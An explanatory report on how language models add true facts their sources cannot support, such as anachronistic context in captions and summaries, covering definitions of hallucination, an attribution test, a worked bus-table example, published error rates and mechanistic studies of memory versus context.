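# When language models add true facts that their source cannot support: anachronistic and out-of-scope context, and how to detect and measure it

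## What counts as outside the source

An out-of-scope addition is a true statement that a language model includes in a description of a source although the source cannot support it. The source may be a document, table, chart or whole archive. A typical case is a caption that mentions the 2020 pandemic when the data series it describes runs from 2015 to 2018. The model draws such facts from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The addition is also an anachronism if the added fact, assumption or wording comes from outside the source's time range.

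Ordinary fact-checking does not catch this error, because a checker who looks up the pandemic will find that it took place and pass the sentence. The harm is that the reader then believes the series extends to 2020, or that whoever compiled it already knew what came next. A historian reading a catalogue entry and an analyst asking what anyone could have predicted in 2018 both need to know where the source's information ends. To find the error, a checker has to decide beforehand what the source covers and what a writer may add to it.

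### Source support and factuality

A source supports a statement if a reader could establish the statement from that source alone. Factuality is whether the statement is true of the world, whatever the source contains. The research literature usually calls source support "faithfulness", though usage varies. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some authors treat the input document as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same. Their survey distinguishes the two and measures factuality against world knowledge.

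Because the answers are independent, a statement can fall into any of four combinations.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | Correct description | Faithful repetition of an error in the source |
| The source does not support it | Out-of-scope addition | Fabrication or misreading |

A supported statement can be false because the source is wrong, or because the world has changed since its publication. *HalluLens* (2025), by Bang, Ji and colleagues, gives an example in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer faithful to the document is "Mars", so "Paris" would be wrong here even though the Games did take place there.

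The Paris answer and the pandemic remark are both true, but their sources don't support them. The Paris answer contradicts its source, while the pandemic remark is about something the bus, sales or rainfall series doesn't cover. There are separate terms for contradicting a source and for adding information absent from it.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers call unsupported model output "hallucination". Ji and colleagues give the standard definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. Their intrinsic example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. In their extrinsic example, a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccine trials adds that China has already started its own trials. In another extrinsic example,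 a model given a table of statistics from one basketball game reports the result and adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games. That may well be true, but the table can't support it because it covers only one game.

An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls the true ones "factual hallucinations". A more recent survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), keeps the same sense of "extrinsic". In its example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text.

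Not everyone uses the words this way. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) notes that work on large language models had begun to reserve "hallucination" for statements that are false or unverifiable, since true additions can make a response more informative. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) links the shifting definitions to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where there is often no source to be faithful to. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use "extrinsic" for output that is factually incorrect. Bang and colleagues use it for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and classify content unsupported by the input as "intrinsic".

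The pandemic remark shows how a reported score depends on the definition of hallucination. Under the definitions of Ji and colleagues, the remark is an extrinsic hallucination. Yona and colleagues would not count it, because it is true. Bang and colleagues would call it intrinsic, because the input does not support it. Readers need to know which definition a published hallucination rate uses, because a benchmark that penalises only false statements will not count true anachronisms as errors.

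### The attribution test

The most usable test of whether a source supports a statement comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) call a statement attributable to a source if a "generic hearer" would affirm the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the statement filled in. The hearer must interpret the statement relative to a stated time. For example, readers need to know when "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was written to know what it means. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't specify a time, so a checker has to work it out from the context before applying the test.

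In their study, raters first read the model's output without the source and decided whether they could tell what it meant. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. An output failed if any part was unsupported, or if its wording was misleading or dropped important context. The instructions compared this standard with a journalist's, under which the writer of the source would agree that the output represents it accurately. Raters did not have to judge whether the source was right. This makes the test suitable here, because an unsupported addition fails even if it is true.

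Rashkin and colleagues treat a table's context as part of the source. Their raters saw the table, its highlighted cells, its title, and the title and text of the surrounding section. A caption may therefore name a city that appears only in the heading.

The hard cases involve inference and background knowledge. If a passage gives Harrison's date of birth and an album's release date, a reader can work out that he was 25 when it was released, and the authors accept this inference. Another of their examples lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only if they already know that these three films make up the trilogy.

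Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that assuming a generic hearer hides this problem, because real raters differ in what they know. A news article in their data says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a "green jacket" and collected his sixth, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a rater who follows golf would see this as a paraphrase rather than a new claim. They therefore label a summary sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document alone does not imply it but the document and world knowledge together do. A sentence is "Contradicting" if the document implies that it is false, and "Fabricated" if it contradicts nothing in the document but does not follow even when world knowledge is added. About 9 percent of the summary sentences they annotated were Out-Dependent.

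The label covers both outside knowledge that helps the reader understand something the article reports, as in the golf case, and facts that come entirely from outside the source, as in the pandemic case. A checker may want to separate the two. Both satisfy the definition because D and E together imply everything that E implies alone. The definition also assumes that D and E never conflict, so it does not cover the Olympics on Mars case.

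Annotators can easily miss dates that come from outside the source. One passage that Ding and colleagues re-examined concerns a Booker Prize shortlist and mentions only that the prize is in its 46th year. The summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. All the annotators of an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, had marked that sentence as consistent with the source, although the year isn't in it. Another summary calls an explosion in July 2013 the last one at a chemical plant. The article reports the explosion, but readers would need outside knowledge to tell whether another followed. Words such as "last", "first", "still" and "record" often imply something about a longer period than the source covers.

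### Writing the scope statement

A scope statement, a short written record of what the source covers and what a writer may add, settles these questions before the checking starts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a general argument for having one in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues argue that no one can settle the disagreement without first stating the reference world (what counts as true for the task), the view (what the model can see of it) and the conflict policy (which side prevails when they disagree).

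Their framework needs a separate "not supported" verdict to catch out-of-scope additions. It labels each claim, meaning a single checkable statement, as true, false or unknown, and counts an output as hallucinated only if at least one claim is false. When the source is the reference world, a true statement about something the source does not cover is labeled unknown, so it does not make the output count as hallucinated.

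For example, an invented table gives monthly bus boardings in an English city from 2015 to 2018. It has 48 rows and two columns, month and number of boardings. Its scope statement could read as follows:

| Element | Entry for the bus table |
|---|---|
| Period | January 2015 to December 2018 |
| Place | The city named in the title; no other town and no national total |
| Population | Boardings on local buses, which are not the same as passengers |
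| Variables | Month and number of boardings; nothing on fares, routes or weather |
| Reference date | 31 December 2018 |
| Permitted inferences | Sums, differences, percentages, rankings and trends calculated from the rows; no causes and no forecasts |
| Permitted common knowledge | The calendar, the meaning of the column headings, and the fact that the city is in England |
| Conflicts | The table prevails over other records |

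The period limits what a statement may be about, while the reference date is the last date from which the writer may use information. "October 2018 remains the busiest month on record" is about a month inside the period, but nobody could know that it "remains" so without later figures. A remark that officials subsequently revised the 2018 total also requires later information. The phrase "in the pre-pandemic years" is a subtler case, because it can accompany accurate figures for 2015 to 2018 even though no one writing at the end of 2018 could have chosen it.

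The population entry also rules out "more residents took the bus," even though it sounds like a paraphrase of "boardings went up." Boardings can go up because more people are riding or because the same people are riding more often, and the table doesn't show which.

Checkers will disagree most about what counts as common knowledge, and no general rule fixes its limits. A workable approach is to list the kinds of facts the writer may assume, such as full names or the offices people held on the date of the source, and to require support for everything else. The list can be longer for specialist readers. Checkers with different backgrounds should work from the same list.

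### Six claims about a bus table

Suppose that annual boardings in the invented table add up to 36.0 million in 2015 and 39.6 million in 2018, and that the busiest month is October 2018. A model writes this caption:

> Bus boardings in the city rose by a tenth between 2015 and 2018, and December 2018 was the busiest month. Fare cuts drove the growth. Deregulation had opened bus services outside London to competition in 1986. London accounts for about half of all bus journeys in England. Bus use fell sharply in the 2020 pandemic.

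| Claim | Source support | Factuality | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardings rose by a tenth | Yes, by arithmetic | True | Correct description |
| The busiest month was December 2018 | No; the table gives October | False | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Bus use fell in the 2020 pandemic | No | True | Out-of-scope addition, later than the source |
| Deregulation came in 1986 | No | True | Out-of-scope addition, earlier than the source |
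| London has about half of England's bus journeys | No | True | Out-of-scope addition, another place |
| Fare cuts drove the growth | No | Unknown | Unsupported cause |

The claim that boardings rose by a tenth passes, although no cell contains that figure, because a reader can add up the months and compare the totals to get exactly 10 percent. The scope statement permits that arithmetic. Anyone with the table could affirm the sentence "According to the table, boardings rose by a tenth."

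The wrong peak month is the simplest of the errors. The claim is entirely within the scope, and a checker can see from the table alone that it is wrong.

The pandemic claim breaks both time limits because it concerns a year after the period and relies on information from after the reference date. The 1986 claim falls outside the period but doesn't break the reference-date limit. A person writing in December 2018 could have known about deregulation, so a filter that removes everything after the reference date would let the claim through. It still fails the attribution test because the table begins in 2015. This makes it an anachronism in the sense used here, although it doesn't leak future information. The difference matters a great deal in a forecasting test but little in a caption, where both claims mislead the reader about what the table contains.

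London's share falls outside the source because of the place, not the date. It was about half throughout the period, and a writer in 2018 could have looked it up. A checker who looks only for suspicious dates will miss this kind of addition.

The sentence about fare cuts claims both that fares fell and that the cuts caused the growth. The table has no fare column, so the first claim is outside its variables; if fares did fall, it is a true addition like the others. Even a fare column could not establish the second claim, because two series can move together without one driving the other. If an outside study established the cause, the sentence would be Out-Dependent under the labels of Ding and colleagues; without such evidence, it would be Fabricated. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), which deals with the evaluation of summaries, lists inferring causal relationships not stated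 in the source among the things that make a sentence hard to grade. Careful graders may disagree about such sentences, which is why the bus scope statement explicitly excludes causes.

### Outdated knowledge in a newer source

A model's knowledge can also be older than its source, because its training text stops at a cutoff date and users routinely give it sources written later. For example, an article from spring 2025 refers to Donald Trump as the serving US president, but a model whose training text ended in 2024 may summarise it with the words "former president Trump". As in the pandemic case, the model has used parametric knowledge from one period to describe material from another. But the result is usually false at the date of the source, and the source often contradicts it outright. This is a boundary case because it shares a cause with out-of-scope additions, but most instances are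 intrinsic errors, which an ordinary check against the source can find.

Two papers from 2023 document the pattern in systems of that time. In *FREDSum*, a collection of French political debates with summaries, all three models tested gave speakers titles that had once been correct but no longer were, ChatGPT most of all. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* reports that pre-training made a summarisation model's summaries of newer articles more faithful overall, but also led the model to insert outdated information.

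Some additions are hard to classify. A summary of a debate might call a deputy "a former minister" because the deputy once served as one. The description is true, but if the transcript doesn't support it, it is out of scope. Calling the deputy "a minister" would be false. The checker has to ask whether the title was accurate on the date of the source and, separately, whether the source gives it.

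### Whether a true addition is an error

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about whether a summary may contain true facts from outside its source. Maynez and colleagues found "no consensus" that year, but they argued for allowing such facts because people who write summaries draw on background knowledge, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. In their example, an article on the London mayoral race never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one of the models' summaries both add "2016".

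Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, made the same case with a news article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The model's summary introduces him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article gives neither his first name nor his office, but both help a reader who does not follow European politics. Cao and colleagues concluded that true and false additions should be treated differently, and they trained a summariser with a penalty only for the false ones.

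Some later systems add context on purpose. KAHAN, which Yang, Deng and Kan (2025) built to turn tables of market prices into reports, uses a language model as a domain expert to add economic background and explanations. With GPT-4o, 72 percent of sampled KAHAN reports included macroeconomic context, compared with 42 percent when the researchers prompted the same model directly. Causal relationships per report rose from 1.53 to 4.87. A language model acting as a judge scored the KAHAN reports at 8.26 out of 10 and the plain ones at 6.89. The factuality check compared numbers with calculations from the data and general claims with Wikipedia's finance articles, so a statement could pass without any support in the price table. A sentence like "fare cuts drove the growth" tends to raise a report's score on this scale.

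In *TimeCAP* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model summarizes a time series and includes background the numbers do not contain, such as climatic influences on the weather, and another model predicts an event from that summary. The contextual summaries alone improved the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by about 22 percent.

Strict source-based tasks, by contrast, count unsupported additions as errors even when they are true. *HALoGEN* (2025) counts unfaithful statements in a summary as hallucinated "even if factually correct". In *SCOPE* (2025), the grading prompt for questions about tables requires every piece of information to be directly inferable from the data. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs the judge to mark a sentence unfaithful if it introduces any new information, or if the judge is in doubt. FaithBench, whose annotators passed the Booker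 sentence, has an intermediate "Benign" category for unsupported statements that a reader would accept or welcome, but Ding and colleagues found it too subjective to apply consistently.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Juncker's office and the year of the mayoral election both fall within the period and subject of their articles, and both identify something the article is already about. A scope statement that permits full names, current offices and the date of the event would allow both, and a strict checker could accept that. Neither example justifies adding the pandemic to the bus caption, because that addition identifies nothing in the table and refers to a time two years after the table ends. The published case for true additions is good for those that identify something in the source, but much weaker for those that extend beyond its scope.

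The strict rule is also more practical, because a checker needs only the source. Under the tolerant rule, someone must also find out whether each addition is true, and Cao and colleagues' annotators had to search Wikipedia and Google to do so. The risk of tolerating additions depends on how often they are wrong. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous in the systems of 2020, while in Cao and colleagues' sample about half of the added names, dates and figures were true. Ji and colleagues say this risk is why most of the literature treats even possibly true additions with caution.

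In the remaining cases, whether a true addition is an error depends on how the text will be used. It is an error if readers will take each sentence as a report of what the source contains. This applies to captions and text alternatives for charts, catalogue entries for archives, summaries of medical or legal records, and any evaluation that asks what someone could have known at a given date. Ji and colleagues likewise describe tolerance for unsupported content as very low in summarisation and in text written from data, and somewhat higher in dialogue, where a system should also keep the user engaged. A market commentary, a briefing for newcomers or a teaching text may need background that no single source supplies, and a strict rule against additions would make these worse.

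Many real requests call for both a description and some context for it. The writer can include both on the same page by keeping them separate. The caption can say, "The table shows that bus use rose by a tenth between 2015 and 2018", and a note headed "Background", with its own source, can report that bus use fell in 2020 during the pandemic. Reporting that fall in the caption would be a fault.

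## How often models add such facts, task by task

Most published error rates for source-based writing combine true additions with false ones, and many also include contradictions. A rate of 80 percent could come from a model that misreads its sources, one that invents details, or one that adds accurate background. The few studies that count true or possibly true additions separately find roughly 3 to 15 per hundred outputs, with wide differences between models. Nearly all of those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

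### News summaries

In an early count, now of historical interest, Maynez and colleagues had four summarisation systems each write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Three annotators marked whatever the article did not support. Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of the summaries contained something unsupported. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the marked summaries were true.

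Only 3 to 8 percent of all summaries were unsupported by the article but true. BertS2S had the highest figure, and it was the only one of the four systems trained on a large body of general text before being trained on news. The count is conservative because a summary qualified only if all three annotators judged it true as a whole, so a summary that added a correct year and an invented name was not counted.

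The journalists' own one-sentence summaries contained outside material in 73 percent of cases, slightly more often than the systems' summaries, at 63 to 72 percent. Each journalist's sentence had originally introduced its article, so the rest of the article did not have to repeat what it said. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries of 66 short passages, written by ten chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Human annotators, most of them specialists in the field, marked each unsupported statement. They labelled a statement "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic makes it acceptable to a reader, and "unwanted" if it contradicts the passage or is both unsupported and untrue. They labelled it "questionable" if people might not agree to call it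 a hallucination.

Each summary took the label of its worst statement. "Benign" was the worst label for 5 percent of the summaries by Phi-3-mini and 21 percent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 10 percent across the ten models. These figures miss any benign statement in a summary that also contained something worse. They also aren't general rates, because the researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed.

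Counting questionable and benign statements as errors, along with unwanted ones, changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth of the ten models to a tie for seventh.

The benign label does not exactly match the category of out-of-scope additions. In one example, the passage mentions *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the summary identifies it as one. In another, the passage reads "I ate a lot for lunch," and the summary makes a general claim about a different subject, "Overeating causes obesity." The label also includes reasonable inferences, such as calling a university's student body diverse when the passage gives only its percentages.

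Some true additions fall outside the label. One passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020 without naming what they are cases of, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators marked this as unwanted, although the cases were of COVID-19 and the addition is true. So even trained annotators do not reliably sort true additions from false ones. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, and 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones.

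### Answers and overviews from retrieved material

In retrieval-based writing, a system fetches passages or records and gives them to a model to write from. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 such texts from six models of 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The models answered everyday questions from three passages, wrote overviews of restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised news. Two annotators independently marked every unsupported or contradictory stretch of text, called a span.

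The annotators counted all unsupported statements as hallucinations, but added the label "implicit_true" to those that might be true. Examples are the name of a local officer that the source does not give, and a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The label means only that the statement may be true. It covers 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans, or 13.5 percent. The table gives totals for each task, added up from the published counts for each model.

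| Task | Texts | Marked spans | Possibly true | Share of marked spans | Possibly true spans per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5,934 | 2,927 | 846 | 29% | 14 |
| Overviews from data | 6,198 | 9,290 | 907 | 10% | 15 |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 2,072 | 175 | 8% | 3 |

In the last two columns, possibly true additions make up a much larger share of the errors in answers than in data overviews, but they appear about equally often in both. The share is lower in the overviews only because they contain so many other errors. News summaries are lowest on both measures, with a share only slightly below that of the overviews but far fewer such additions per text.

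The wording of the prompts does not explain the difference. Niu and colleagues told the models to answer strictly from the passages, and to write the overviews only from the data without making anything up. The prompt for news summaries had no such instruction, yet the summaries had the fewest additions.

Stronger models added less. GPT-4 produced fewer than 2 possibly true spans per hundred texts and GPT-3.5 about 3, while the Llama 2 models produced 16 or 17. However, these spans made up 9 to 19 percent of each model's errors, with no clear relation between that share and the model's strength.

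In the overviews, models also often treated an empty field as a "no". If a record had no information about outdoor seating, for example, they described the restaurant as having none. This mistake accounts for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's overviews. Such a statement may well be true, but the record doesn't establish it. The same mistake is worth checking for in any description of a table with gaps.

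Errors of all kinds were also more common towards the end of answers and news summaries, so a checker with little time could start there.

### Descriptions of data records

For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) gathered new data with the Quintd tool so that none of it could have been in the models' training data. The test set has 100 records each of weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics over time, and short lists of facts about people, places and other entities. Three small open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and GPT-3.5 described each record, and paid annotators marked the errors word by word.

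Between 76 and 86 percent of the open models' outputs contained at least one error, compared with 61 percent for GPT-3.5. The annotators distinguished statements that contradict the data from uncheckable statements, which the data can neither confirm nor refute. Between 42 and 57 percent of the open models' outputs contained at least one uncheckable statement, compared with 29 percent for GPT-3.5. In the researchers' example, a record gives only a phone's colours and display size, and the text adds that the phone is produced in Finland. That statement is uncheckable whether or not it is true, so the uncheckable percentages include both true and false additions.

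The mix of errors depended heavily on the kind of record. Descriptions of entities averaged 1.01 uncheckable statements and only 0.11 contradictions. Weather forecasts, which had the longest texts and the most complex data, averaged more than eight errors of all kinds. Kasner and Dušek conclude that models tend to introduce extra information when the input is simple. Another possible explanation is that the models had read about the same people and places in training, but could not have read about next week's weather. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

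Other evidence on short sources is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that some models made more unwanted statements about shorter passages, and that these were often extra details that were hard to confirm from outside references. In the news summaries that Niu and colleagues studied, errors increased with article length, from 0.29 per summary for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third. Those counts include misreadings, and there is more to misread in a long article.

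All of these counts depend on who marks the errors. Kasner and Dušek had GPT-4 mark them as well as human annotators. The humans and GPT-4 each marked about a fifth of all words, but only about 6 percent of words were marked by both. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than any individual mark.

### Chart captions

Research on chart captions has a standard way to describe outside context, Lundgard and Satyanarayan's four-level scheme, which sorts a caption's content by what the writer needs to produce it. *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme. For a chart of the bus table, the scheme works as follows.

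| Level | Content | Sentence about the bus chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built: title, axes, labels | The chart shows monthly boardings from 2015 to 2018 |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons, such as extremes | October 2018 was the busiest month |
| 3 | Trends and patterns | Boardings rose over the period |
| 4 | Context and knowledge of the field | Bus use fell in the 2020 pandemic |

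A reader can check the first three levels against the chart and its data. The fourth usually requires knowledge from elsewhere, so out-of-scope additions appear at that level. A level-4 sentence can still be within scope if the chart's title or notes supply the context.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 summarise 20 line charts of data over time. They found 199 errors in 1,083 sentences, the most common being wrong trend directions and omitted details. But they asked the models only for levels 1 to 3, and none of their ten error types covers true outside context, so the study didn't measure how often models add sentences like the one about the pandemic. The researchers consider level 4 desirable but difficult, and note that a financial summary needs to account for major events.

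*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,187 captions from six systems, including GPT-4V and Google's Bard, and found at least one error in 82 percent of them. One of its error types, "out-of-context", would include true additions, since it covers any information that does not exist in the chart. In the paper's example, a caption for a chart of US voter turnout by ethnic group states that Vietnamese voters have the highest turnout among Asians, but the chart does not divide Asian voters into smaller groups.

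Huang and colleagues call a caption "factual" if it agrees with the chart, so a true out-of-context statement counts as a factual error. They did not check which out-of-context statements were true. They describe out-of-context errors as one of the more obvious faults of small systems built for captioning, whereas errors by the general models more often involved reading values off the axes.

More recent work on captions concentrates on numbers. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) compares the figures in a model's caption, excluding dates, with those in a reference caption, and checks any mean, minimum or maximum against the data. A sentence about the pandemic would pass both tests. The paper also reports that over 98.6 percent of about 2,900 captions by Gemini 2.0 Flash were factually correct. The model had instructions to stay within the data, but the check covered statistical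 claims and trends, so a caption could pass it and still mention events from outside the chart.

No published figure exists for captions in which a model should describe only the data. The closest is the 42 percent that Yang and colleagues report for macroeconomic context in GPT-4o's market reports, where such context was welcome.

### Transcriptions of old texts

A model that transcribes a historical page can introduce an anachronism without adding any fact. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on images of 18th-century Russian printing, which uses letters that the modern alphabet has dropped. A model may replace an old letter with its modern equivalent. It may also insert archaic letters from the wrong period, which Levchenko calls over-historicisation.

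The usual measure of transcription quality counts wrong characters without regard to their period, so it cannot show either tendency. Levchenko therefore also measures the share of historical characters that the model preserves and the rate at which it inserts archaic ones. Gemini and Qwen models transcribed more accurately than conventional text-recognition software but also over-historicised. Having a model correct the transcription afterwards made the results worse.

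We cannot separate true additions from false ones here, because a letter is not true or false of the world. But this is the only study in this section that records which period an error comes from. The period may matter more than the total number of errors to an archive that wants to search or date texts by their spelling. A transcription with archaic letters in the wrong places looks authentic, and a reader without the original has little reason to doubt it.

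### Summaries that widen the scope

A summary can also go beyond its source by leaving out details. Suppose a trial found that a treatment reduced pain in 60 adults at one hospital in 2019, and the summary reads "The treatment reduces pain." The summary adds no new fact, but its claim now covers all patients at all times. Changing the verb from past to present tense is enough to remove the time limit.

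*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the research supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

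The newer models in the study tended to generalise more than the older ones, so a model that makes fewer errors of other kinds does not necessarily stay closer to its source's scope.

The study did not test whether the broader conclusions were true. Many could be, if other trials support them, and those would be out-of-scope additions as this report defines them: true claims that the source cannot support. A checker who looks for unfamiliar names, dates and events will miss them, because every noun in these conclusions comes from the source. The checker can instead compare each conclusion with the population and period entries in the scope statement.

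### Scores for current models

The most recent figures come from public leaderboards. The software company Vectara has run one since 2023, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes its original version. Each model writes short summaries of articles with a median length of about 217 words, under instructions to use only the text provided. A small detection model classifies each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, and the hallucination rate is the share classified as inconsistent.

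According to Vectara, the five best models in August 2025 had rates of 0.6 to 0.9 percent on that version. Vectara then introduced a larger, harder set of documents. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports March 2026 rates on the new set of 10.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. Both the documents and the models are different, so the rise from under 1 percent to over 10 does not show that models got worse.

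FACTS Grounding, another leaderboard, tests whether responses are grounded in long documents. It combines the verdicts of three language models acting as judges, which reduces the effect of a judge that favours its own outputs. Both leaderboards can show which of two models stays closer to its sources on the same documents and instructions, but neither reports how much of the unsupported content is true.

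The scores do not set an upper limit on true additions either, because automatic judges often fail to flag them. Tamber and colleagues built a stronger judge and tested it on an enlarged FaithBench of 750 summaries. For each summary, they also gave the judge nine others of the same article with human annotations. Even with these, it labeled 50 of the 84 benign summaries consistent. When the researchers added "benign" as a separate label, the judge applied it to only 10 of the 84.

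Published accuracy figures for these detectors don't settle the question. Tamber and colleagues excluded benign summaries when they compared detectors, and Bao and colleagues had grouped them with the consistent ones. On the remaining FaithBench summaries, the open version of Vectara's detector scored 53 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. This test was unusually hard because the detector was used to help select the passages. On three other collections, the detector scored 64 to 77 percent.

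A model can therefore have a low rate on either leaderboard and still add true facts often, and a high rate may have little to do with such additions. The rates are also a limited guide to ordinary use, because the models were told to use only the source and many users never give that instruction. To find out how often a current model adds true facts, researchers would need to repeat what Maynez and colleagues did in 2020, having people mark each unsupported statement and then check whether it is true.

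## Why models add facts the source does not contain

The source and the model's training both influence every word a language model writes. Researchers have traced how the two combine, mostly in open models and mostly by giving the model a source that contradicts what it learned in training. They have done much less work on the milder case, in which the model adds a true fact that the source doesn't contain.

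### How a model chooses the next word

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, so the place where the next word will go can take in "boardings" or "2018" from the table above it. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately and adds associations from training. The model sums the results:

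new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a model captioning the bus table has written "Boardings rose until 2018, before the". Attention can draw on the table's headings and years, but the table contains nothing about what came next. The feed-forward layers can still add whatever training linked to bus use around that date, and "pandemic" may be the most likely next word. Its probability doesn't show whether it came from the table or from training. Once the word is in the caption, it becomes part of the prompt, and the model can base later words on it just as it does on the table.

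### Why a familiar name brings other facts with it

A model starts recalling facts about a name before the sentence specifies which fact is needed. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that early feed-forward layers first add many related attributes to the vector at the end of the name. The words "is owned by" then pass the requested relation to the final position. Finally, attention heads in later layers use that relation to extract one attribute, "Apple".

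To see what the first step loads, the researchers took the name's vector from partway through the model and converted it into a ranked list of tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Stark" and "2020". For "Chromecast", GPT-J's included "HDMI", "Google", "Android" and "2016". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

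The associations are loose. For example, the list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This looseness may be why the same process produces both true and false additions.

These experiments used names and a direct cue for one fact. A well-known dataset title, or a date range such as 2015 to 2018, plausibly triggers similar recall, and an open-ended request for a caption may let the model include more of what it recalls. Geva and colleagues did not test either possibility.

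### When the source contradicts what the model learned

The standard experiment puts a false statement in the prompt and asks about it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones. Individual attention heads had a large influence on the answer. When the researchers reversed the contribution of one "memory head" in a small model, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose to 88 percent and the share of memorised answers fell to 4 percent.

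Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again relied more on memory. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in only 17 of the 31 models and vanished in two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Rewording the question could change the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. Some small models appeared to follow the prompt faithfully about who wrote a book only because they had not memorised the author.

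The form of the source affects whether a model follows it at least as much as the choice of model does. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base models followed a false claim stated in a single sentence in 65 to 87 percent of cases, and the tuned models did so in 22 to 37 percent. The tuned models followed the same claim in 88 to 99 percent of cases when it came in a coherent passage with supporting detail. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the source at least 94 percent of the time when they had a single source and no cue to recall the competing answer.

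Real sources are usually more like the coherent passage, so a recent model will probably report what a document states, even if that conflicts with what the model learned in training. The pandemic remark is different because nothing in the table contradicts it.

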